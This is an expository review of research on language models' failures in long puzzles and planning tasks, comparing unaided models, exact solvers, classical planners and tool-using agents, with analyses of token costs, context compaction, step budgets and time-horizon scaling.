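In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks and River Crossing from six pairs upwards. They also reported that the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten disks. Move 40 is about 400 tokens into the answer. A shortage of output space, real or perceived, can explain why a list of moves breaks off, but it can't easily explain an illegal move near the beginning.

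Accumulated error explains more of the result. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 per cent of its attempts, the rate that a constant accuracy of 99.3 per cent per move would produce. The same accuracy would give 43 per cent with seven disks, 3 per cent with nine and 0.1 per cent with ten, because each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A small, constant error rate therefore looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

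A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. If half of the attempts with eight disks have gone wrong by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7 per cent per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 58 per cent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. In one comparison, the model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Individual moves therefore seem to become less reliable in larger puzzles, even near the start. The accumulation of risk over many moves also does little to explain an error at move 4 of River Crossing.

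Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether chance caused the collapse. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long list gives it many opportunities for an unlucky pick. They removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and the model still collapsed in every puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi it collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than with the randomness.

Sinha and colleagues read the Tower of Hanoi results as failures of execution, since the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong. Two results from opposite sides of the dispute support this reading. The models could write a correct program for the puzzle, and giving them the algorithm didn't help them carry it out, so they probably already knew the rule. The program is weaker evidence that they can work out a rule themselves, because solutions to Tower of Hanoi are common in training data.

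Lawsen later distanced himself from his Comment. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had intended it as "obvious satire". He realised that he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about that quality. The Comment also credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. This origin is a reason to check the Comment's claims, but those about the token count and the unsolvable puzzles hold up when checked.

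Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the argument that models fail because they lack room to write out long answers. They split Tower of Hanoi into a series of short requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 reasoning model. Each request gave the current position and asked for only the next few moves. In ten attempts at each size, the model still failed consistently with around eight or more disks.

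This is good evidence that a lack of room did not cause the failures. It doesn't show whether the puzzle's structure did, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest, because the model must still get all 255 moves right, however many requests they are spread over. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, it would do so only 8 per cent of the time. The results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, with difficulties starting at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

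Results on River Crossing were very different when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. This version has a simple solution in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer moves but has very few valid solutions. In this puzzle, the length of a plan matters little compared with the difficulty of finding it.

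### Unaided reasoning and an exact solver

A tool can take over the part of the work where a model makes mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that language models can't keep exact track of a changing state for long and should leave this to other software.

In the main test, a model has to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The shortest solutions have between 1 and 60 swaps. Finding a shortest solution takes no search, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the row one step closer to the target. The difficulty, much as in Tower of Hanoi, is tracking the row's order correctly after each swap.

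Guo and colleagues propose that the chance of an error rises with each step. At step *d* it is *ε*<sub>0</sub> + *γd*/*L*, where *ε*<sub>0</sub> is the error rate at the start and *γ*/*L* is the amount by which it grows per step. Adding up these rates over *m* steps gives an upper limit on the probability of a run without errors:

exp(−*mε*<sub>0</sub> − *γm*(*m* + 1)/(2*L*))

The term with *m*<sup>2</sup> makes accuracy fall faster than it would with a constant error rate. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the starting rate is 2 per cent and the growth is 0.1 percentage points per step:

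| Steps in the shortest solution | Constant error of 2% | Rising error | GPT-4o, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 10% | Below 10% beyond this length |

Guo and colleagues chose these values to fit the GPT-4o results, so the close match is not independent confirmation. However, a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles favoured a rising error rate over a constant one. Sinha and colleagues also found a rising error rate in models that don't reason first.

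The "deterministic horizon" of the title is the number of steps at which a model solves half of the puzzles. It was 22 for GPT-4o and ranged from 19 to 31 across the twelve models in the study. For a 95 per cent success rate, the formula gives GPT-4o about 2.4 steps. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left its horizon at about 28, so the size of the context window was not the limit.

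In another condition, the models could call a program that solves the puzzle exactly by breadth-first search. On puzzles of more than 20 steps, the models solved 17 to 42 per cent unaided and 76 to 94 per cent with the program. Five of the twelve were:

| Model and year of release | Horizon in steps | Solved unaided | Solved with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) | 19 | 17.2% | 76.1% |
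| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 28 | 24.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 22 | 28.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 29 | 39.7% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 27 | 34.8% | 93.6% |

The program itself makes no mistakes. The remaining failures came from the models, which formatted a request badly or copied the answer incorrectly.

Other kinds of help improved results much less. Telling a model the length of the shortest solution added 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging it to reason for longer added at most 1.2. Training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 5,000 solutions of the shortest length added 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues interpret these small gains as a sign that the limit comes from the design of today's language models. As a model writes more, it has to spread its attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text, over more material.

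They admit several weaknesses in this argument:

- The training experiment used one small model, so a larger model or more examples might have done better.
- Their mathematical limit on how many states a model can tell apart is far too generous to explain the results. For GPT-4o it comes to about 2<sup>18,425</sup> states, while a row of 16 items has only about 2<sup>44</sup> arrangements.
- The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11 per cent of the growth in errors that the theory needs.
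- The link they found between horizon and model size rests on four models, and at least one other formula fits those four equally well.
- The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their true horizons may be longer.
- Few real tasks come with an exact solver, so the measured benefit of the tool is an upper limit.

One of the three also works for two AI companies that may profit from tool-using systems. Guo and colleagues say that the companies neither funded the research nor took part in it.

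The results of Sinha and colleagues give further reason to doubt a general limit of 19 to 31 steps. DeepSeek-R1 kept a running total over more than 100 steps in their test, but its horizon was only 29 steps when it had to track a whole row of items. The horizon therefore depends on both the model and how much it must remember at each step. GPT-5, which managed more than 2,100 additions, was not among the twelve models.

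A broader comparison suggests a smaller benefit from tools for strong models. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) used 44 kinds of task, from arithmetic to Sudoku and Tower of Hanoi, and left out any problem whose shortest solution wouldn't fit into a model's output limit. Without tools, the overall accuracy of three models from August 2025 fell by 16.81 per cent for GPT-5, 15.86 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 43.95 per cent for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three.

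### Acting on the puzzle one move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave models a tool that moves one disk at a time in Tower of Hanoi, rather than a solver that produces the whole plan, as in Guo and colleagues' test. The tool blocks illegal moves and returns the new position, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the disks. The model sees the full history when it chooses each move, and in principle it can recover from any mistake, because it can always undo a legal move.

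With this setup, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both from 2025, failed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution in one answer, which suggests that poor state tracking was not the whole problem. They kept returning to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, they repeated a sequence of moves they had made before from the same position about 40 per cent of the time.

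Eight disks have only 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible arrangements. A blind search that keeps a list of visited states would visit all of them in a fraction of a second. The models also had their visited states in their history but didn't use them to avoid repeats.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. As the number of disks grew, the choices became less like either player's, so the models were following habits that no longer suited the position rather than exploring. One explanation from Su and colleagues is that a model can partly recite a familiar solution when it writes the whole plan at once, but when it acts in the environment, a single wrong move takes it to positions that such solutions never pass through. Self-conditioning could also contribute, since the history fills up with the model's own poor moves, but Su and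 colleagues did not test this.

Su and colleagues ran each test only once, on one game with at most eight disks. The models in the environment were standard versions without long reasoning, the kind that Sinha and colleagues found to be sensitive to their own mistakes, so reasoning models might do better.

Together with the other experiments, the study still shows that a tool's benefit depends on which part of the work it does. An exact solver does both the planning and the execution. With a Lua program, the model supplies the rule and the program executes it, so the model can solve the puzzle with 15 disks in a few thousand tokens. When an environment only reports the position, the model must choose every move, and the number of calls still grows with the length of the plan.

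### Frontier models on classical planning problems

Performance on puzzles with a single well-known rule is weak evidence of general planning ability. PlanBench, which researchers have often used to test language models, covers a broader set of problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) uses four of its problem sets to compare models working alone with a system of agents built around PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. In updated results, GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, did much worse alone than with the system, with which it solved every problem in three of the sets and more than 90 per cent in the fourth. Gemini 3 Flash, released in late 2025, averaged about 97 per cent either way, so two models from the same period can differ greatly in how much they need outside help.

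However, PlanBench problems are small. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They used the same eight competition domains as in their work on generated heuristics, but wrote 45 new problems for each so that no model could have seen them. The models had no tools and wrote out each plan themselves. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted.

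In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string. A classical planner ignores names, so its results stay the same, but a language model can no longer draw on what it has learned about trucks or blocks. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360:

| Model or planner | Year of release | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0 | 0 |
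| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a common baseline planner | 2010 | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar, a competition winner | 2023 | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 2023 | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any planner when the names were meaningful, and nearly as many as the best planner when they were random. In four domains it could still recognise the original problem under the random names, for instance from Sokoban's grid structure, so familiarity may have helped it there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names than with meaningful ones.

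The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 |

The models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Spanner and Childsnack. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often uses the simple method of putting every block on the table first. In Sokoban, which has no such shortcut, it falls behind the planner. In Miconic, a lift can carry its passengers one at a time, so finding a plan is easy, and all three planners solve every problem. The models' failures there probably come from having to write very long plans without a mistake.

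Even so, the plans are far longer than one would expect from a horizon of 19 to 31 steps. Several have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic. If the error rate were constant, a model would need to be 99.96 per cent accurate at each step to have a 50 per cent chance of writing a valid plan of that length.

Models still need enough tokens for the reasoning that comes before the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The planners were limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem, but they ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even where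 they solve as many problems. The planners also keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

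## What a tool-using agent runs out of

A language model that writes a whole plan in one answer processes its instructions once. A tool-using agent calls the model after every action, and each time the model normally processes the instructions and the whole history of the run again. The agent's token use therefore grows faster than its number of actions.

### The token account of a run

Suppose an agent has to find out why a company's nightly backup fails. The first call to the model contains 5,000 tokens of fixed text: general instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and a request to list the log files, and the software returns the list. These add 1,500 tokens to the history, so the second call contains 6,500 tokens. The model then requests one of the logs, and the third call contains 8,000.

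If the fixed text has *c* tokens and every step adds *k*, call number *t* reads *c* + *k*(*t* − 1) tokens. Adding up the calls in a run of *T* steps gives a total of

*T* · *c* + *k* · *T*(*T* − 1)/2

In a long run the second term dominates, so doubling the number of steps makes the model read almost four times as much. The table applies the formula to the backup example. Its costs use OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Astra, which *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives as $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million cached ones.

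| Steps | Tokens read in the last call | Tokens read in total | Cost at full price | Cost with ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18,500 | 117,500 | $1.18 | $0.28 |
| 50 | 78,500 | 2.1 million | $21 | $2.79 |
| 100 | 153,500 | 7.9 million | $79 | $9.31 |
| 200 | 303,500 | 30.9 million | $309 | $34 |
| 400 | 603,500 | 121.7 million | $1,217 | $127 |

A 200,000-token context window fills up after 130 steps, so the two longest runs need a larger one. A million-token window would last for 663 steps, about five times as many, but the model would process 25 times as much text in total.

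Caching makes it cheaper to read the same text again. A provider can store the results of the calculations a model carries out for each token and reuse them when the next call begins with the same text. With ideal caching, each token costs the full price once and a tenth of that each later time. This cuts the bill for a long run by almost nine tenths, but doubling the run still more than triples the bill. Caching also doesn't shorten the text, so the window still fills up after 130 steps.

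Real runs save less than this. In tests by Lai and colleagues, 62.2 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's input tokens came from the cache. They estimate its bill for 600 tasks at $3,003, while the input alone would have cost about $6,600 at full price. Nearly all of the tokens are input. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5 averaged 11.9 calls, 845,000 input tokens and about 6,300 output tokens per task. Many agent tasks are longer. The 138 tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026), which come from everyday uses of AI, take about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average.

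An agent can read less by requesting several tool calls in one turn. In the backup example, an agent that makes 220 calls one at a time reads 37 million tokens, while one that makes them in 22 turns of ten reads 3.6 million. However, calls made in the same turn can't use each other's results. In *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of trip and shopping planning, GPT-5.1 bundled its calls this way. GPT-5.2 worked more step by step, took nearly ten times as many turns and got better results.

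The other way to save is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Suppose the agent writes a 5,000-token summary after every 50 steps and continues from only the fixed text and that summary. Over 200 steps, it reads about 9.4 million tokens, including those it reads to write the summaries, instead of 30.9 million, and it never reads more than 85,000 in one call. Each further 50 steps adds about 2.4 million, so the total now grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the window never fills as long as the summaries stay short.

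Compacting far more often, about every four steps, would cut the agent's reading by roughly another two thirds, but each summary loses information. The model has to predict which details will matter later, and a log warning that seemed irrelevant at step 12 may explain the fault at step 90. If the summary left out the warning, the agent must find and read the log again. It may also repeat a failed repair that the summary didn't mention.

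### An agent beside a classical planner

| | Classical planner | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Expands a state, often in about a microsecond | Calls a model, which reads the history again |
| Cost of later steps | About the same as earlier ones | Rises until the agent compacts its history |
| Untried options | All on the open list | Usually not recorded |
| Effect of trying an action | Changes a simulated state | Changes real files, accounts or messages |
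| Return to an earlier state | Always possible | Possible only if the agent can undo its actions |
| Knowledge of the result | Exact, from the problem description | Whatever the tool returns |
| Typical first limit | Memory for states | Context window, or a cap on steps or money |
| Work for a plan twice as long | Can be the square of the earlier work | About four times the earlier reading |

The largest difference is in the last row. The agent avoids the combinatorial explosion by exploring only one sequence of actions, so it depends on choosing well at each step or on noticing and repairing its mistakes.

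Recovering from a bad choice is harder for an agent than for a planner. When a path stops looking promising, A* takes the next state from its open list. An agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out which earlier choice caused it, and think of an alternative, because the standard loop doesn't record the options it passed over. Even a complete history may not help. The models that Su and colleagues tested on Tower of Hanoi kept returning to positions already in their history.

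An agent must also reverse the real effects of its actions, where that is possible. In Lai and colleagues' tests, fifteen models issued about 136,000 commands, only seven of which were undo commands. An agent can also repair a file by writing to it again, so this measure is narrow, but it suggests that the agents rarely backed out of a line of action.

### Did the budget cause the failure?

An agent that exhausts its budget might have been close to finishing, or it might have been repeating steps without making progress. Rerunning the same tasks with a higher limit can distinguish the two cases.

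Lai and colleagues did this with 600 tasks in simulated workplace computer systems. In each task, other agents give false or outdated reports. For example, one might report that a software update has succeeded when a dashboard shows that the new version is failing. The agent under test must then check the dashboard, reverse the update and complete routine closing steps, such as releasing a lock on a shared resource. It passes only if it meets every required check. The reference solutions take 7 to 18 steps, with an average of 10.3, so they all fit within the standard limit of 20.

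| Model | Passed, 20 steps | Passed, 30 steps | Passed, 40 steps | Reached the limit, 20 steps | Reached the limit, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
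| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

With a limit of 20 steps, Claude Opus 5 failed about 449 of the 600 tasks but reached the limit in only three, so almost all of its failures had some other cause. Its pass rate rose by 1.8 points when the limit doubled, which is more than those three tasks could account for but no larger than the standard error of a single pass rate.

Claude Opus 5 also did worse on longer tasks without running out of steps. It passed 32.2 per cent of the tasks whose reference solution has at most nine steps and 13.6 per cent of those with twelve or more. The strongest agents often stop too soon. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate in the main comparison, 28.7 per cent, and reached its limit of 40 in 1 per cent of tasks. Lai and colleagues report that it frequently ended its run without releasing locks or handing over work to other agents. Both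 it and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58 per cent of these closing actions.

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-step limit in 89.2 per cent of tasks, but a shortage of steps seems to explain only part of its failures. When the limit was raised to 40, it still reached it in 44.0 per cent. The extra steps let the agent finish about 45 more tasks in every hundred, but it passed only ten of those. Lai and colleagues found that it spent many of its steps rereading the same files and repeating commands. Over the 600 tasks, it searched its messages 2,707 times, compared with 134 times for Claude Opus 5.

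Another result suggests that the step limit was a minor cause. When Lai and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash at its low reasoning setting instead of the high one, it passed 13.5 per cent of the tasks within the original 20 steps. That is slightly more than it gained from twice as many steps. It was the only one of ten models that did worse with more reasoning.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, did run out of steps while it still had useful work to do. Its pass rate more than doubled when the limit rose from 20 steps to 40, then rose only to 30.7 per cent at 60, where it reached the limit in 3.3 per cent of tasks. Because failed runs also cost money, the average cost per passed task fell from $4.44 at 20 steps to $3.50 at 40. A fixed limit can also reverse a comparison between models. At 20 steps Gemini 3.7 Flash was 7.5 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was 3.5 points ahead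 when each model had as many steps as it could use.

These tasks take only about ten steps, so they are a weak test of whether agents exhaust their budgets on much longer ones. Searching the web for an obscure fact can take far more actions. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, whose questions require many searches across many pages. They sorted each run by how it ended: with the right answer, with a full context window, with no tool calls left, or with a wrong answer given early. All the agent programs they compared, using models from 2025, failed on more than half of the questions.

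Which budget ran out depended heavily on the program around the model:

- ReAct, a basic agent loop, adds the full text of up to ten web pages to the history after every search. It mostly ran out of context window.
- Search-o1 has a model summarise the pages first, which keeps the history shorter. Almost all of its failures came from using up its tool calls.
- Open Deep Research, a program from Hugging Face, uses one agent to manage another. It often stopped early, and in 10 per cent of its runs it used no tools at all.

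Yen and colleagues then wrote a program of their own, SLIM. Its search tool returns only titles, addresses and short extracts, and a separate tool fetches the most relevant part of a page that the model chooses. SLIM also compacts the whole history at regular intervals. With GLM-4.7 Flash, a model whose weights are public, the results on BrowseComp were:

| Program | Tool calls per question | Cost per question | Right answers |
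|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.8 | 3.0 cents | 2.0% |
| Search-o1 | 155.3 | 15.9 cents | 7.7% |
| SLIM | 51.8 | 4.9 cents | 17.3% |

Better use of the context window therefore more than doubled the number of right answers at a third of the cost of Search-o1. But 83 per cent of runs still failed, often for reasons other than a shortage of tool calls. SLIM could make up to 150 calls per run and averaged 51.8, so at most about 35 per cent of runs can have used all 150. Nearly half of all runs must therefore have failed with calls left.

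SLIM compacts on a fixed schedule, which may discard the history at a bad moment. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, let the agent choose the moment. Their system, CORAL, gives the model two extra tools. One records its progress and the facts it has confirmed. The other clears the history and starts again from that record. Zhu and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 103 questions from GAIA, a set that requires web research, with eight attempts at each:

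| Agent | Tokens read per run | Model calls per run | Resets per run | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1,078,000 | 45.3 | None | 19.4% |
| CORAL, instructions only | 314,000 | 21.8 | 4.3 | 20.4% |
| CORAL, after training | 136,000 | 15.2 | 0.21 | 42.8% |

The instructions alone cut the reading by 71 per cent but hardly changed the number of right answers, so a crowded history was not the untrained model's main problem. Accuracy doubled only after Zhu and colleagues trained the model on examples of web research and record-keeping. The ReAct agent had no such training, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gain came from the record and how much from more practice at research. The trained model rarely cleared its history, and it used fewer tokens mostly because it made a third as many calls. Zhu and colleagues think an agent with a written record avoids searching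 again for information it has already found.

Frequent resets also have a drawback, because each one throws away the history an agent needs to repair an earlier mistake. But a long history can also hide the mistake. In one BrowseComp run, a ReAct agent settled on the wrong person or thing early on and could no longer find the error among 42 search results. The CORAL agent, which had recorded each fact as it confirmed it, recovered. On the first 150 BrowseComp questions, the two tools raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, from 22.7 to 30.7 per cent without any training. A stronger model may therefore be limited more by its history, and less by its research skill, than Qwen3-8B was.

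### When the task has a budget of its own

An agent has a limited number of tokens and steps. Many tasks also have a limited resource of their own, such as a traveller's money or a company's cash, which the agent can use up while it still has plenty of tokens.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days. The company starts with one million dollars and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients through 34 tools, and it can write programs to analyse the company's databases. The company pays its costs immediately, but revenue may take weeks to arrive. The agent can't directly observe how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run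 ends.

The agent can take unlimited turns in each simulated week. At the start of every week, the software clears the agent's history except for a file of notes, so a full run has about 71 resets. Chen and colleagues introduced these resets because existing agent programs didn't manage the context window reliably enough over 500 days. They ran each of sixteen models three times, and the table shows eight of those models.

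| Model | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run | Model fees for that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | $265 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | $153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | $348 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | None | $365,000 | Not given |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | $75,000 | $67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | $71,000 | $92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 | $154 |
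| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt by day 59 | $4 |
| Fixed rule | – | $15.8 million | None |

Across all sixteen models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, and only the first three models in the table ever finished with more money than they started with. The bankrupt companies ran out of cash because the models made poor decisions, and a larger starting balance doesn't make a loss-making company profitable. Caution often failed too. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to trouble by spending less and waiting, and even its best run lost 93 per cent of the money.

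The fixed rule in the last row uses no language model. It keeps prices and service levels constant, concentrates advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computer capacity to recent use. It beat every model, but Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best, whereas each model had three attempts and could not learn from one to the next. The result shows that a simple policy can do well in this market, but not that an agent could easily have found it in a single run.

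The models' results also changed a great deal between versions of the paper, while the rule's result stayed the same. In the first version, three models beat the rule and Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*. With three runs per model and such large differences between runs, the order of the leading models is uncertain.

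The best agents made up for some of what they lack compared with a planner by writing their own simulations. On day 469, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast the company's cash over the remaining weeks under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. It could then compare the consequences without spending any of the company's money. But agents don't always use free turns. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and Codex, two programs for software development, both took far fewer turns and did worse.

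When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished with less than the starting million. They conclude that agents are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. The result would be stronger evidence if they had also shown that some strategy makes a profit in 50 days, since a new company pays for advertising and development before its customers pay their bills.

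*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a simulated company that starts with $200,000 and runs for a year. Only three of twelve models consistently finished with more than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, but GLM-5's model fees were one-eleventh as high. An agent's model fees are therefore a poor guide to how well it manages the money in its task.

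In DeepPlanning, the limits are a traveller's time and money. An agent must plan a two-to-seven-day trip minute by minute, using tools that look up trains, hotels, restaurants and opening hours. In separate shopping tasks, it must fill a cart to match a customer's wishes at the lowest total price. The agent only searches databases and builds a plan or a cart, so it can revise any choice without harm.

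Zhang and colleagues allowed 400 tool calls per task. GPT-5.2, the best of the models they tested in January 2026, used about 224 per trip and got 35.0 per cent of the trips entirely right. It scored much higher on the separate parts of the task, with 88.5 per cent for plans that would work in practice and 83.3 per cent for meeting the traveller's wishes. A single error, such as an overlap in the timetable or a total above the budget, makes the whole trip count as wrong.

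The researchers also examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged only 73 calls on the travel tasks. The most common problems concerned the plan as a whole, with 101 in the travel runs and 52 in the shopping runs (one run could have several). Some plans had two activities at the same time. Some carts missed the cheapest combination of products and coupons, which may include a more expensive product because it qualifies for a discount on the total. An agent that picks the best item at each step can't find such a combination unless it goes back and changes a choice that looked right at the time. Zhang and colleagues found that agents still don't do this reliably.

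## How much further a larger budget takes an agent

Doubling the step limit helped some agents on tasks of about ten steps but barely helped others. Those tests kept the tasks the same, so they can't show how much a larger budget increases the length of task an agent can complete. Showing that requires a measure of length that applies to many kinds of work, and researchers often use the time a skilled person would need.

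### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, built the best-known measure of this kind. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe how it works in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and a program scores each one. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. An agent then attempts each task several times without help, and the time it takes doesn't count.

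METR fits a falling curve to the agent's results. For a task that takes a person a time *t*, the fitted probability of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *β* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, an agent with a horizon of one hour succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 15 minutes. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes.

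The time a task takes a person is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbed steadily for longer ones. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

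### Twenty times the tokens

In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured how the horizon changes with the token budget on self-contained cybersecurity tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the strongest models' 80 per cent horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

Using 20 times as many tokens increased the length sevenfold. If the relationship is a power law, length grows as the budget to the power 0.65, and doubling the length takes about 2.9 times the tokens. With the same 20-fold increase, blind search with ten actions in every state would gain 1.3 steps, enough to extend a 20-step plan to 21 steps.

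The budget also affects how fast the field seems to be advancing. AISI had estimated that the horizon on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a large budget.

AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task, using 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's. This minimum rises as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. (AISI also says that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions and a week-long one billions. Those figures rise faster than the fitted power allows, so they can only be rough.)

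The minimum is weak evidence that agents avoid the combinatorial explosion, for two reasons. It covers only tasks that some agent solved, so the data exclude any task that needs far more tokens than agents were allowed. The successful run that used the fewest tokens may also just have been the luckiest. A program that chose its actions at random would sometimes find a twenty-step plan on its first attempt, using only twenty steps. The number of steps in its shortest successful run would grow in proportion to the plan's length, even though the average number it needed grew exponentially.

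The horizon is better evidence because it requires an agent to succeed most of the time. If agents needed only the minimum, twenty times the tokens would have lengthened the tasks by a factor of 20 to 72, but the horizon grew much more slowly than that.

Each further gain of the same size in success rate on the same tasks takes a larger increase in budget than the last. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a study with the company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. On the same trend, each further 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, so reaching 55 per cent would take 1.25 billion and reaching 80 per cent about 31 billion.

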